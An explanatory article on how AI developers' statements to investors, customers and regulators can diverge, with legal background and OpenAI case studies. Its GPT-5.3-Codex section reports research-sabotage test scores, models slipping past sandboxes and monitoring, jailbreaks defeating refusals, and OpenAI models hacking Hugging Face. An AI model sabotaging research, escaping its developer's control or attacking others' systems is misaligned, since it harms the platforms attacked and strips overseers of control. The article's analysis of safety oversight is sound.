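# What AI Developers Tell Investors and What They Tell Regulators

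## What AI developers must tell investors, customers and regulators

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) describe their systems to investors in share prospectuses and annual reports, to customers in advertising, to regulators in safety documents, and to lawmakers in testimony. Each audience gives a company different reasons to stress or play down what a system can do and how dangerous it is. A cross-audience inconsistency is a conflict between what a company tells two audiences about the same system at the same time. The best-documented cases concern OpenAI's dealings with lawmakers, the 2026 prospectuses of Anthropic and SpaceX, and the self-driving claims of Cruise and Tesla.

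Google's chatbot Gemini is a mild example. Google offers it to the public as help with writing, planning and learning. Its parent company, Alphabet, describes the same technology in the section of its annual report on what could lose shareholders money. In November 2024, Gemini told a student to die. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compares that incident with Alphabet's filings and finds that the company warned investors of this type of harm both before and after it happened. Both descriptions can be accurate, since a chatbot can be good at homework and occasionally produce something vile, but someone who read only one would have a lopsided idea of the product.

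A mismatch between what a developer tells investors and what it tells regulators might expose a lie, or it might arise because the two sets of rules require different things. Telling the two apart takes some knowledge of the rules.

### The records and their readers

A company files a prospectus (Form S-1) with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before first selling shares to the public, and an annual report (Form 10-K) each year once it is public. A safety framework is a developer's published rules for measuring dangerous capabilities and deciding which safeguards those capabilities require. A system card is a report published with a model that describes its tests, risks and safeguards. The legal consequences of a false statement differ greatly among these documents.

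| Record | Main reader | Public? | Penalty for a false statement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prospectus | People deciding whether to buy shares | Yes | Buyers can sue the company, its directors and others without proving fraud |
| Annual report | Shareholders | Yes | SEC action; investor suits, which must show knowledge or recklessness |
| Investor presentation (private company) | Invited investors | Usually not | Same anti-fraud rule as the annual report |
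| Earnings call (public company) | Analysts, shareholders | Yes | Same anti-fraud rule, with protection for forecasts |
| Advertising | Customers | Yes | Federal Trade Commission orders; state consumer-protection suits |
| Safety framework, system card | Customers, researchers, the public | Yes, with redactions | California: up to $1 million per violation. New York from 2027: $1 million, then up to $3 million |
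| Confidential risk or incident report | A state office or the EU's AI Office | No | The same state penalties; in the EU, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
| Testimony | Lawmakers | Usually | Prison for perjury or for some knowing falsehoods |
| Lobbying paper | Lawmakers, officials | Often not | Seldom any, if it goes to a legislator |

For years, some of the leading AI laboratories did not make the most useful of these disclosures. OpenAI and Anthropic raised money privately, and a private company does not have to file a prospectus or an annual report. It shows investors a slide deck, usually in confidence. The SEC's general anti-fraud rule, Rule 10b-5, also covers lies in that deck, but outsiders see the deck only if someone leaks it or a lawsuit makes it public.

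The federal ban on deceptive advertising is weaker than it looks, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can usually seek fines only after a company breaks an earlier order or a specific rule. Many state laws allow fines for a first offence. The FTC can also demand information without alleging any offence. *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026) describes a September 2025 demand to companies that offer AI companion chatbots, which covered, among other things, what they had told users and parents about their products' negative effects.

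Lying to lawmakers can carry a heavy penalty or almost none, depending on the setting. A witness who lies under oath to Congress commits perjury. A separate federal statute punishes knowing, material falsehoods, sworn or not, with up to five years in prison, but in Congress it covers little beyond administrative filings and formal committee inquiries. It generally doesn't cover a policy paper that a lobbyist hands to a senator's staff. Federal lobbying reports list the spending and the bills but not the arguments. Developers therefore have the most freedom to mislead lawmakers about risk when lobbying, which is also one of the hardest settings to observe.

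### What investors must be told

The risk factors section of a securities filing lists what could lose investors money. An SEC rule, Item 105 of Regulation S-K, requires a company to discuss the "material factors" that make buying its shares "speculative or risky". The SEC has required this section for all share offerings since 1982 and in annual and quarterly reports since 2005, according to Corporate Compliance Insights.

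What a developer must tell investors depends largely on what is "material". A fact or risk is material if a reasonable investor would probably weigh it in deciding whether to buy, hold or sell. For events that may never happen, the Supreme Court held in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that materiality depends on balancing the probability of the event against its size. This matters for AI because the worst outcomes are unlikely but enormous. A hypothetical company worth $500 billion, with a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of being destroyed by a single accident, has an expected loss of $500 million a year, which few investors would ignore. A developer can therefore owe its shareholders a warning about a disaster it considers unlikely.

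The test measures harm to investors, so harm to anyone else counts only to the extent that it could bring the company fines, lawsuits or lost revenue. Allmendinger and colleagues pair the Gemini incident with a second one from the same month, in which changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80 percent. Alphabet's risk factors named no matching type of risk before or after the incident. That omission does not necessarily violate Item 105, and a harm missing from a filing is not always one the company hid. Some scholars and regulators favour "double materiality", under which companies would also report risks to the people their activities affect. The SEC has declined to write AI-specific disclosure rules and relies on ordinary materiality instead.

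The prospectus carries the strictest liability. Section 11 of the Securities Act lets anyone who bought the shares sue if the registration statement, the filing that includes the prospectus, contained "an untrue statement of a material fact" or left out a material fact that the law required. Buyers can sue everyone who signed it and every director, among others, under the U.S. Code's *Civil liabilities on account of false registration statement*. A buyer who already knew of the falsehood cannot recover. Buyers do not have to prove fraud, as *Pleading Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933* explains, and the law firm Bracewell's *Section 11 in Review* calls the claim perhaps the easiest remedy for an investor to pursue and the hardest to defend against.

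Under Rule 10b-5, which covers annual reports, earnings calls and interviews, an investor must also show scienter, meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about it. The rule covers half-truths, which are accurate statements that mislead by what they leave out. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024) that pure silence does not create liability under the rule, though Section 11 does impose liability for omitting a fact that a rule such as Item 105 required the company to disclose.

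A warning can be a half-truth if it describes something that has already happened as only a possibility. In 2018 Google found a flaw that had exposed users' data on its social network Google+, and its parent company, Alphabet, then reported no material changes to its risk factors. A federal appeals court ruled in 2021 that investors could sue over this. By the same logic, a developer takes a legal risk if it warns that its models "may" evade safeguards when it has already seen one do so in a way that would matter to investors.

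Risk factors are an unreliable guide to how much danger a company sees, however, because its lawyers have a strong incentive to list too many. A listed risk gives the company a defence if the risk comes true. Foley & Lardner's *SEC Chair Paul Atkins Pushes Risk Factor Reform* (2026) reports the SEC chair's complaint that risk factors are "written by lawyers for lawyers". The SEC has tried to discourage boilerplate, and when it last amended Item 105 it said it wanted risks to which "reasonable investors would attach importance", according to the National Law Review. Generic warnings remain legal if they appear at the end under their own heading, as Katten's *Recent Cases Clarify When Risk Disclosures Trigger Liability* notes. A paragraph about AI catastrophe in a prospectus may therefore reflect real worry or a cautious law firm, and readers can seldom tell which from the wording alone.

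Atkins wants to shorten the lists of risk factors, and one of his ideas is a shared catalogue of risks common to all industries. Companies and investors disagree about this, according to Bloomberg Government's *SEC Move to Trim Corporate Risks Galvanizes Safe Harbor Debate*. The US Chamber of Commerce wants protection from lawsuits over events that would hit most companies. Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, replied that the useful information about common risks is how each company is exposed to them. Nasdaq asked the SEC to codify that risk factors are only forward-looking, which would weaken claims like the one over Google+. In May 2026 the SEC also proposed letting large newly public companies avoid its more demanding disclosure rules for up to five years, which Bloomberg Tax's *SEC Floats Reducing Issuer Disclosures in Push for More IPOs* (2026)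 said could benefit SpaceX. The change was still a proposal in late October, and adopting it would leave fewer investor disclosures to compare with what companies tell regulators.

Two doctrines let companies speak loosely to investors. The first is puffery, praise too vague for a court to treat as a factual claim. Pao and colleagues, partners at the law firm Cooley, write that courts often treat general statements about safety or responsible governance as puffery. But courts can treat a term with a recognised technical definition as a factual claim, and one court let investors sue Cruise over its "Level 4" autonomy claims but not over "fully driverless". Artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or exceeds people at most valuable work, has no agreed definition, so a claim that AGI is near is probably closer to "fully driverless" than to "Level 4", which would make it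 hard to sue over.

The other doctrine protects forecasts. A 1995 statute shields a company from private lawsuits over forward-looking statements if it labels them and adds meaningful warnings, or if the investor cannot prove that the speaker actually knew they were false. Under the U.S. Code's *Application of safe harbor for forward-looking statements*, this protection covers only companies already subject to the SEC's reporting requirements and excludes initial public offerings. A company selling shares to the public for the first time must rely on an older, court-made defence called "bespeaks caution". According to Venable's *Forward-Looking Statements* (2024), this defence generally requires sufficient cautionary language and no intent to deceive, and private companies can use it too. So the same forecast about future models carries more legal risk in a first prospectus than on an earnings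 call a year later. That alone could make a company's prospectus more cautious than its chief executive's public statements, even if both reflect the same beliefs.

### What the AI laws require

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as the first frontier AI safety legislation in the United States and a milder successor to a bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. SB 53 applies to frontier developers, which are companies that have trained or begun training a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. "Large" frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, have heavier duties.

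A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework, follow it, review it yearly, and explain any material change within 30 days. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, covering basics such as intended uses and restrictions. Large frontier developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card can serve as the report. Developers may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive passages, but they must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

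The rule most relevant to inconsistent statements is the ban on false ones in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). No frontier developer may make "a materially false or misleading statement" about the catastrophic risk its models pose or how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not make such a statement about "its implementation of, or compliance with, its frontier AI framework". Both bans exempt statements that were "made in good faith" and "reasonable under the circumstances", so a sincere claim can still break the law if it was unreasonable.

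California's wording doesn't limit the rule to statements in a particular document or to a particular audience. Read literally, it covers an investor presentation, a podcast or a lobbying paper as well as a system card. The original version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was narrower. The National Law Review summarised it as a ban on knowingly false or misleading statements in documents produced under the Act. The amended text drops both the knowledge requirement and the restriction to those documents, and uses almost the same words as California's.

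The ban concerns only catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. Lost share value does not count as property damage, so the definition leaves out the loss that Item 105 is meant to warn investors about. A company can therefore truthfully report a severe business risk to investors and a low catastrophic risk to the state.

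Enforcement is also modest. Only the state attorney general can seek the civil penalty, and only against large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that breaks the ban faces no fine under this chapter. According to a California Assembly analysis, late amendments to the bill included the good-faith exception and a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

The last limit is that some reports to the state are secret. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including unreleased ones. These summaries and critical-incident reports are confidential and exempt from public-records requests. An earlier version of the bill would have made the assessments public. Outsiders can compare a developer's prospectus with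 its system card, but not with the confidential summaries it sends the state.

Some of this material may surface anyway. SB 53 requires large developers to run an anonymous channel for employees who see a catastrophic danger, and to share those reports at least quarterly with officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses. Connecticut has enacted a similar duty to give directors quarterly summaries. Pao and colleagues point out that if a disaster sinks the share price, investors could use such summaries to argue that the company knew its public account of the risk was false, which could establish the scienter that a Rule 10b-5 suit needs.

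One commenter on the forum LessWrong, in *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, objects that the ban gives companies a reason to avoid discussing catastrophic risk. This worry is more plausible for interviews and blog posts, which are voluntary, than for large developers' system cards, where the law requires the discussion. The good-faith exception also protects a reasonable warning that turns out to be wrong, though lawyers may still advise companies to stay silent.

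New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed the original in December 2025 and the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The Act closely follows California's SB 53, including the good-faith exception and the confidential quarterly summaries, but under the New York State Legislature's *A. 9449* developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if death or serious injury looks imminent. Large developers face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Private parties cannot sue under the Act.

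New York also lets its new oversight office share the confidential risk summaries with other government bodies at its discretion. California's sharing clause mentions incident and employee reports but not those summaries. The New York law does not exclude the SEC as a recipient, so an SEC official could in principle compare a developer's private risk summary with its prospectus.

The European Union's AI Act has placed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. Providers must keep technical documentation on training and testing for the Commission's AI Office, inform companies that build on the model, and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of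 California's threshold. Providers of those models must also test them adversarially, reduce the risks they find, and report serious incidents to the AI Office. Officials must keep what they receive confidential.

The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in answer to a formal request. For a company with €10 billion in turnover, the maximum is €300 million, far above any fine in the American state laws. But the European model rules contain no general ban on misleading the public about risk, which leaves public exaggeration or reassurance to consumer and securities law.

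### Three patterns that critics run together

Complaints that AI developers tell different people different things usually involve one of three patterns, and each needs its own evidence.

Companies sometimes overstate capability to investors, for example by presenting a product as finished when it still needs human help, or a milestone as closer than their engineers think. Securities law targets such claims, and investors are suing under it. Pao and colleagues cite a count by Cornerstone Research, a consultancy, of 16 AI-related securities class actions filed in 2025, up 129% from 2023. The best way to check for exaggeration is usually to compare a sales claim with the company's own test results. Much of the remaining exaggeration escapes liability as puffery or under the protection for forecasts.

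A company may also play down risk to regulators, telling them that a model falls below some threshold or that its safeguards work when staff have evidence otherwise. California and New York wrote their bans on false or misleading statements to cover this. The records that would reveal it are mostly confidential or internal, so outsiders tend to learn of it from a whistleblower, a court case or an accident.

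Developers are also accused of stressing danger to win favourable rules, such as licensing requirements that a rich company can meet and a small rival cannot. This is a form of regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the companies they are meant to restrain. The California and New York bans do not distinguish between understating and overstating catastrophic risk, so as written they also prohibit deliberate exaggeration. Proving a violation would be very hard, because there is no agreed figure for the risk and the good-faith exception protects developers who are reasonably pessimistic. The evidence would have to come from a company's other conduct, such as lobbying against rules that would bind it after warning of catastrophe in testimony, or from private messages in which its executives dismiss the danger.

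Some of the accusations are in tension with each other. A developer that tells investors its model can do an analyst's job and tells lawmakers the same model could help an attacker is being consistent, since both statements imply that the model is powerful. Its statements would conflict if it told investors the model is transformative but told regulators it is an ordinary tool, or if it warned lawmakers of grave danger while assuring customers that it has the problem under control.

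## OpenAI's statements to lawmakers, customers and investors, 2022 to 2026

Much of what OpenAI told lawmakers and investors in these years was private, but the European Commission released records of OpenAI's lobbying, and journalists obtained documents the company had given investors. California also turned OpenAI's voluntary safety rules into legal obligations, which gave outsiders a reason to read them closely.

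### Brussels in 2022, Washington in 2023

In September 2022 OpenAI sent European Union officials a seven-page paper on the draft AI Act. The company argued that GPT-3, the language model that preceded ChatGPT, was not in itself a "high-risk system", although customers could use it for high-risk purposes. Perrigo (2023) published the paper in the TIME article *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, along with European Commission meeting records he had obtained through freedom-of-information requests.

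The high-risk label mattered because the draft Act kept its strictest duties, such as human oversight and traceability, for systems that carried it. If GPT-3 itself were high-risk, OpenAI would carry those duties for every customer and every use. Most of the burden would move to OpenAI's customers if the label applied only to the products they built on GPT-3, such as a tool for screening job applicants. Microsoft and Google had already lobbied for this lighter treatment of model makers.

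OpenAI also made narrower requests. It asked officials to scrap an amendment that would have made a system high-risk if its text or images could pass as human work, and to rely on labelling instead. It wanted exemptions for modest uses in education and employment, such as drafting exam questions for a teacher to check. It also wanted to update a model for safety reasons without waiting for a new official assessment. The company described its safeguards at length and called its approach to these risks "industry-leading".

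On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee that if AI went wrong, it could go "quite wrong". He asked for a government agency that would license the most powerful AI systems and could "take that license away and ensure compliance with safety standards". A month later Perrigo published the Brussels paper. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now told him that OpenAI asked politicians for regulation and boasted about its safety work, but refused when anyone proposed making that work a legal minimum.

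OpenAI replied that EU policymakers had asked for the paper, that the draft had changed a great deal since, and that it had spoken publicly about the technology's growing capabilities. The dates support this reply to some extent. OpenAI wrote the paper before releasing ChatGPT, and Altman testified two months after the release of GPT-4, a much stronger model. The high-risk rules also dealt mostly with everyday harms, such as unfair hiring or grading, while the licences Altman proposed were for models more capable than most then in use. Someone could sincerely believe that GPT-3 needed no special rules and that its successors might need a licence. If a conflict requires contradictory statements about the same system at the same time, the paper and the testimony do not conflict.

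Altman's remarks in London later in May are harder to reconcile with his testimony. He told reporters that he had "a lot" of criticisms of the AI Act and that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply. He soon withdrew the threat. Within one month he had asked American lawmakers for binding rules that did not exist yet and resisted European ones that were close to passing. He may have thought the European draft was a bad law. But a company that supports regulation in general and objects to each particular bill gets the same practical result as one that opposes regulation, and outsiders can't distinguish the two from testimony alone.

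One statement to officials does concern a current product. On 31 March 2023 an OpenAI employee showed Commission staff ChatGPT's safety features and, according to the official record, told them that the company could adjust instructions so that the model refused to explain how to make dangerous substances. Perrigo points out that researchers had already got past such refusals with specially worded prompts, known as jailbreaks. The employee's claim was true but incomplete. The omission was probably not an attempt to hide the problem, since OpenAI had acknowledged in its public GPT-4 report two weeks earlier that jailbreaks still worked.

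Much less is public about what OpenAI told investors in 2023. The company published a warning from its operating agreement, which advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation" because it might be difficult to know what role money would play after AGI. The warning is closer in tone to the Senate testimony than to the Brussels paper. Both investors and senators heard that the technology could transform the world, a claim that could also encourage investment.

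The EU law that resulted gave OpenAI much of what it had asked for. The text that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out both the earlier wording that treated general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk and the amendment on human-looking content. Parliament instead created a category for "foundation models" with a shorter list of duties, which OpenAI told Perrigo it had supported. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, another campaign group. It is hard to tell how much of this was OpenAI's doing, because larger companies were lobbying for similar changes.

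The final Act, adopted in 2024, still applies the high-risk label to uses, including many in hiring and education, and exempts some systems that do only preparatory or narrow procedural work. But it also places separate duties on the makers of general-purpose models, however customers use them. OpenAI used about 3 × 10²³ operations to train GPT-3, roughly a thirtieth of the Act's threshold for "systemic risk", while outside estimates for GPT-4 are about 2 × 10²⁵, twice the threshold. OpenAI's claim about GPT-3 therefore fits the law that followed well. Its broader argument, that the risk lies in the use and not in the model, fits it less well, and the company has since moved away from that argument. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a later policy document, uses the language of systemic risk and lists "loss of control", meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or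 shut down a model.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, an AI agent for programming, on 5 February 2026. Altman said it was the first of the company's models to reach "High" for cybersecurity under its safety framework. Within days the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken California's SB 53 by skipping a safeguard that its framework requires at that level. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the case could become the first test of the law.

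The dispute is about one row of a table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Each row gives the threshold for a level of dangerous capability, the severe harm that could follow, and the required safeguards. A model is High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. For such a model, OpenAI requires protection "against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment". A misaligned model pursues aims its developer did not intend, for instance by sabotaging research or copying itself out of the company's systems.

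That entry has no further condition. OpenAI relies on wording in the column on harms, where it wrote that a High model could get around its sandboxes and monitoring "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", and so undermine its control of every other risk. OpenAI defines long-range autonomy elsewhere in the document as the ability to carry out a long sequence of actions, sufficient for something like a cyberattack, without human direction, and to manipulate people successfully where the attack needs it.

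In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), which it published with the model, OpenAI said it had "recently realized" that its wording was ambiguous, and that it had always meant to require the safeguards only when High cybersecurity capability comes together with long-range autonomy. It said it had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had such autonomy, so the requirement did not apply. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model had gone through the full testing process and that an internal panel of experts, the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the judgement.

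Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, answered that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". But in April 2025, ten months before the dispute, Zach Stein-Perlman's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025) had listed misalignment safeguards as a consequence of High cybersecurity capability, added "probably", and called the text confusing on whether autonomy was the real trigger. Stein-Perlman also wrote there that OpenAI "historically abandons its promises whenever convenient", so he had reason to favor the strict interpretation. His uncertainty about it is independent evidence that the wording was ambiguous.

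The unconditional reading still seems more natural, because OpenAI put conditions such as "for external deployment" into other entries in the same column and could have put one here. However, the column's heading, "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", gives some support to a conditional reading, since a safeguard against a particular risk serves little purpose if that risk cannot arise.

Even on the strict reading, OpenAI could have satisfied the rule by showing that the model could not act alone, because the framework lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the claims that can support a case for safety against misalignment. But the strict reading requires OpenAI to demonstrate the lack of autonomy in a formal report before it uses the model widely, while OpenAI's own reading requires only that it has seen no sign of autonomy.

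The system card shows that OpenAI could not have met the higher standard at the time. The company had no "robust evaluations and thresholding" for long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests. It had monitored internal use of its coding agents for five months and thought the results suggested a low tendency to misalignment. But it reviewed the model's actions only afterwards, and conceded that the monitoring fell short of what a formal report on internal deployment would need.

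OpenAI's announcement to customers on the same day, *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026), had a different emphasis. It advertised a model that could take on "long-running tasks" and build complex games and apps "over the course of days". In one demonstration, the model worked on two games "autonomously over millions of tokens" (a token is a word or part of one). OpenAI also described the model as "instrumental in creating itself", because staff had used early versions to find faults in its training and manage its deployment. This claim is relevant to the complaint because the disputed safeguard applies to large-scale use inside the company.

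These statements do not strictly contradict the safety claim. Working for days on a racing game while a person or script occasionally types "fix the bug" is very different from planning and completing a cyberattack without direction. Some of the test results also support OpenAI's claim. The model solved none of the multi-stage hacking scenarios that the security firm Irregular gave it, which required planning and recovery from errors. On other challenges it often asked for hints or gave up, against its instructions, and Irregular had to prompt it to continue.

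Other results in the system card, however, suggest that the model could work autonomously. It completed 80 percent of the scenarios in simulated attacks on computer networks, up from 53 percent for its predecessor, and OpenAI wrote that its steady progress suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". Testers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw it make new findings in difficult security work after tens of hours. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not show a lack of autonomy when an earlier, weaker model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks alone.

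The closest thing to a real conflict concerns Terminal-Bench, a benchmark that measures how well an agent operates a computer through typed commands. It was the only substitute test for autonomy that OpenAI named in the system card. In the launch post, OpenAI told customers that the model had set a record on Terminal-Bench 2.0, scoring 77.3 percent against 64.0 for the previous Codex model. In its safety case, however, OpenAI treated results from tests of this kind as showing no long-range autonomy. Both claims can be true if the threshold for autonomy is higher still, but OpenAI had not set a threshold, so nobody outside the company could check.

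OpenAI also handled uncertainty about cybersecurity differently from uncertainty about autonomy. It had no definitive proof that the model was High in cybersecurity, but it applied the misuse safeguards because it could not rule that out. It had no proof about autonomy either, but it treated the missing evidence as a reason not to apply the misalignment safeguards. OpenAI had written in its framework that a single round of capability testing gives "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", which is an argument for caution in both cases. The difference may be because the cybersecurity tests were better developed and the model had passed all three. A less favorable explanation is that OpenAI had spent months building its misuse safeguards and did not have adequate misalignment safeguards ready.

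Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex showed little covert deceptive behaviour but scored 0.88 out of 1 on tests of sabotaging AI research when instructed to, up from 0.66 for the previous Codex model. Apollo warned that gains like this may weaken any safety argument that rests mainly on what a model cannot do. OpenAI's argument about autonomy relied partly on such limits. However, the tests used short tasks in a sandbox, and Apollo did not test whether the model could hide its sabotage under realistic monitoring.

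The California attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not comment on investigations, even to confirm or deny one. If the office did take up the complaint, OpenAI's claim that the framework's wording was ambiguous would help more against the charge of making misleading statements than against the charge of not following the framework. SB 53's good-faith exception covers only the first charge, so a court would have to decide what the framework required. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the alleged breach embarrassing because the law requires a company to do little more than choose its own safety plan, change it as needed, and be honest about it. OpenAI could easily have changed the wording before the release, and it has answered this criticism least well.

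Later events made the disputed safeguard look more important. In July 2026 OpenAI models hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Calvin and Johnston told Fortune (2026) that the model involved seemed to meet the framework's highest threshold, "Critical", at which OpenAI has promised to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. That model was newer and unreleased, so the incident does not show that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy in February. But it resembles the harm in the disputed row, in which a capable model gets past the company's own containment. In August OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and began preparing another version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

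OpenAI voluntarily disclosed the July incident, which SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules did not cover, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The company, which had lobbied against the law in 2025, then asked California to strengthen it. An expert told Fortune (2026) that the request might partly reflect a wish to prevent a catastrophe, and that tougher rules could also hinder competitors. OpenAI could have reversed its position in response to new evidence, since its own models had just done something the law did not cover.

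### The definition of AGI in the Microsoft contract

OpenAI's public definition of AGI, from its 2018 charter, is "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The company has used the term for years to describe its mission. The term also had legal force in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, its largest early backer, where it determined what each company owned.

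The software developer Simon Willison collected the successive versions of the clause in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026). When Microsoft invested in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner. Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would end once OpenAI achieved AGI, so the parties needed a way to tell when that had happened. The phrase in OpenAI's charter didn't provide one, because reasonable people could disagree for years about whether a system outperforms humans at "most" valuable work.

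In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that the two companies had dealt with this in an undisclosed 2023 agreement. Under the agreement, OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. The report drew on documents that OpenAI had distributed to investors. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the profit test as an addition to the older idea of outperforming humans at valuable work.

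In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft changed the procedure for declaring AGI. An independent panel of experts would now have to verify any declaration by OpenAI, according to Microsoft (2025). Microsoft's rights to models and products would last until 2032 even if AGI came first. Its exclusive rights, its share of OpenAI's revenue and its access to confidential research methods still depended on the panel's decision, though the access to research methods would end in 2030 at the latest. In February 2026 the companies said that the contractual definition of AGI had not changed.

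Two months later, OpenAI and Microsoft removed most of what was left of the clause. Under the terms OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April, its payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap, and Microsoft's licence is no longer exclusive. Willison concluded that the clause was dead. OpenAI did not say what had happened to the rights over research methods, so part of the clause could survive.

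| Terms | How the parties would establish AGI | What depended on it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | No public test | Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology |
| 2023, as reported | Systems able to generate about $100 billion in profit for early investors | The same rights |
| October 2025 | OpenAI declares it and an expert panel verifies it | Exclusivity, OpenAI's revenue payments, access to research methods |
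| April 2026 | Not needed for payments | Payments run through 2030 regardless |

The $100 billion profit threshold in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft is weak evidence that OpenAI privately thought of AGI as a way to make money, though many people took it as proof. The two companies negotiated the contract with opposite interests. OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI early, because the declaration would free it from its obligations. Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI and had a strong incentive to make a declaration difficult, so it would likely have asked for a high profit threshold whatever either company believed about the technology.

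The profit test is also a poor measure of intelligence. Microsoft itself earned more than $100 billion in its 2025 financial year, mostly from software and cloud services that are not considered AGI. A system that outperformed most workers might earn far less if several competitors offered the same thing. The figure was attractive because accountants had some hope of agreeing on whether it had been reached.

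When money depends on a definition, each side has a reason to stop the other from stretching it. If OpenAI had declared AGI to escape its obligations, Microsoft could have gone to court, and a judge would have read the clause. No one has that kind of stake in how the word is used publicly. In January 2025, weeks after the report about the profit test, Altman wrote on his blog that OpenAI was now confident it knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it". At the time, the company did not expect to make its first annual profit until 2029, so it was probably years away from meeting the contractual definition. Altman's qualifier makes the statement defensible, but a lawmaker who read it had no official way of knowing that OpenAI had agreed a different and far more demanding test with its main investor.

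The difference between audiences was mild, but investors had a definition of AGI that the public lacked, and it was the one with consequences. The 2025 terms were an improvement because OpenAI and Microsoft both announced them and an outside panel would have had to give a reasoned verdict. The April 2026 terms removed that check along with the clause. OpenAI cited simplicity and "long-term clarity", which are plausible motives for two companies with so much at stake on a disputed word. When Altman named "a personal AGI" for "everyone on Earth" as one of OpenAI's goals in June 2026, the company's payments to Microsoft no longer depended on whether any system met the definition.

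### What OpenAI told investors in 2026

In March 2026, CNBC reported on a document that OpenAI had shared with prospective investors in its latest funding round, which had raised $110 billion by February. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Flags Microsoft as a ‘Risk Factor’ Ahead of Potential IPO* summarises the report. The document resembled a prospectus, with sections on risks to the transaction and the business. OpenAI told investors that Microsoft supplied "a substantial portion of our financing and compute" and that its own business could suffer if Microsoft changed or ended the partnership. It also listed as risks its heavy capital spending, need for computing power, litigation with Elon Musk's company xAI, and unusual structure as a public benefit corporation under a foundation. It warned that a regional conflict affecting the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC could bring "severe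 disruptions" to its supplies.

An OpenAI spokesperson played down the document, calling it a standard legal disclosure unconnected with any share offering. The spokesperson said similar language had been in place for years and described Microsoft as a critical long-term partner. The explanation is believable, because lawyers readily list risks. But the warning about Microsoft had substance, since the two companies rewrote their agreement the following month, on terms that also gave OpenAI more freedom.

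None of the reported risks concerns dangerous models. In the same few weeks, OpenAI was telling the public that it could not rule out that GPT-5.3-Codex would automate cyberattacks. In March it extended the same High safeguards to a general-purpose model, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). The news coverage is poor evidence that the document left out safety, because a business reporter would pick the line about Microsoft over a paragraph on cybersecurity. It would be a striking omission if OpenAI had told investors nothing about these risks, although they could also read the system cards, which are public.

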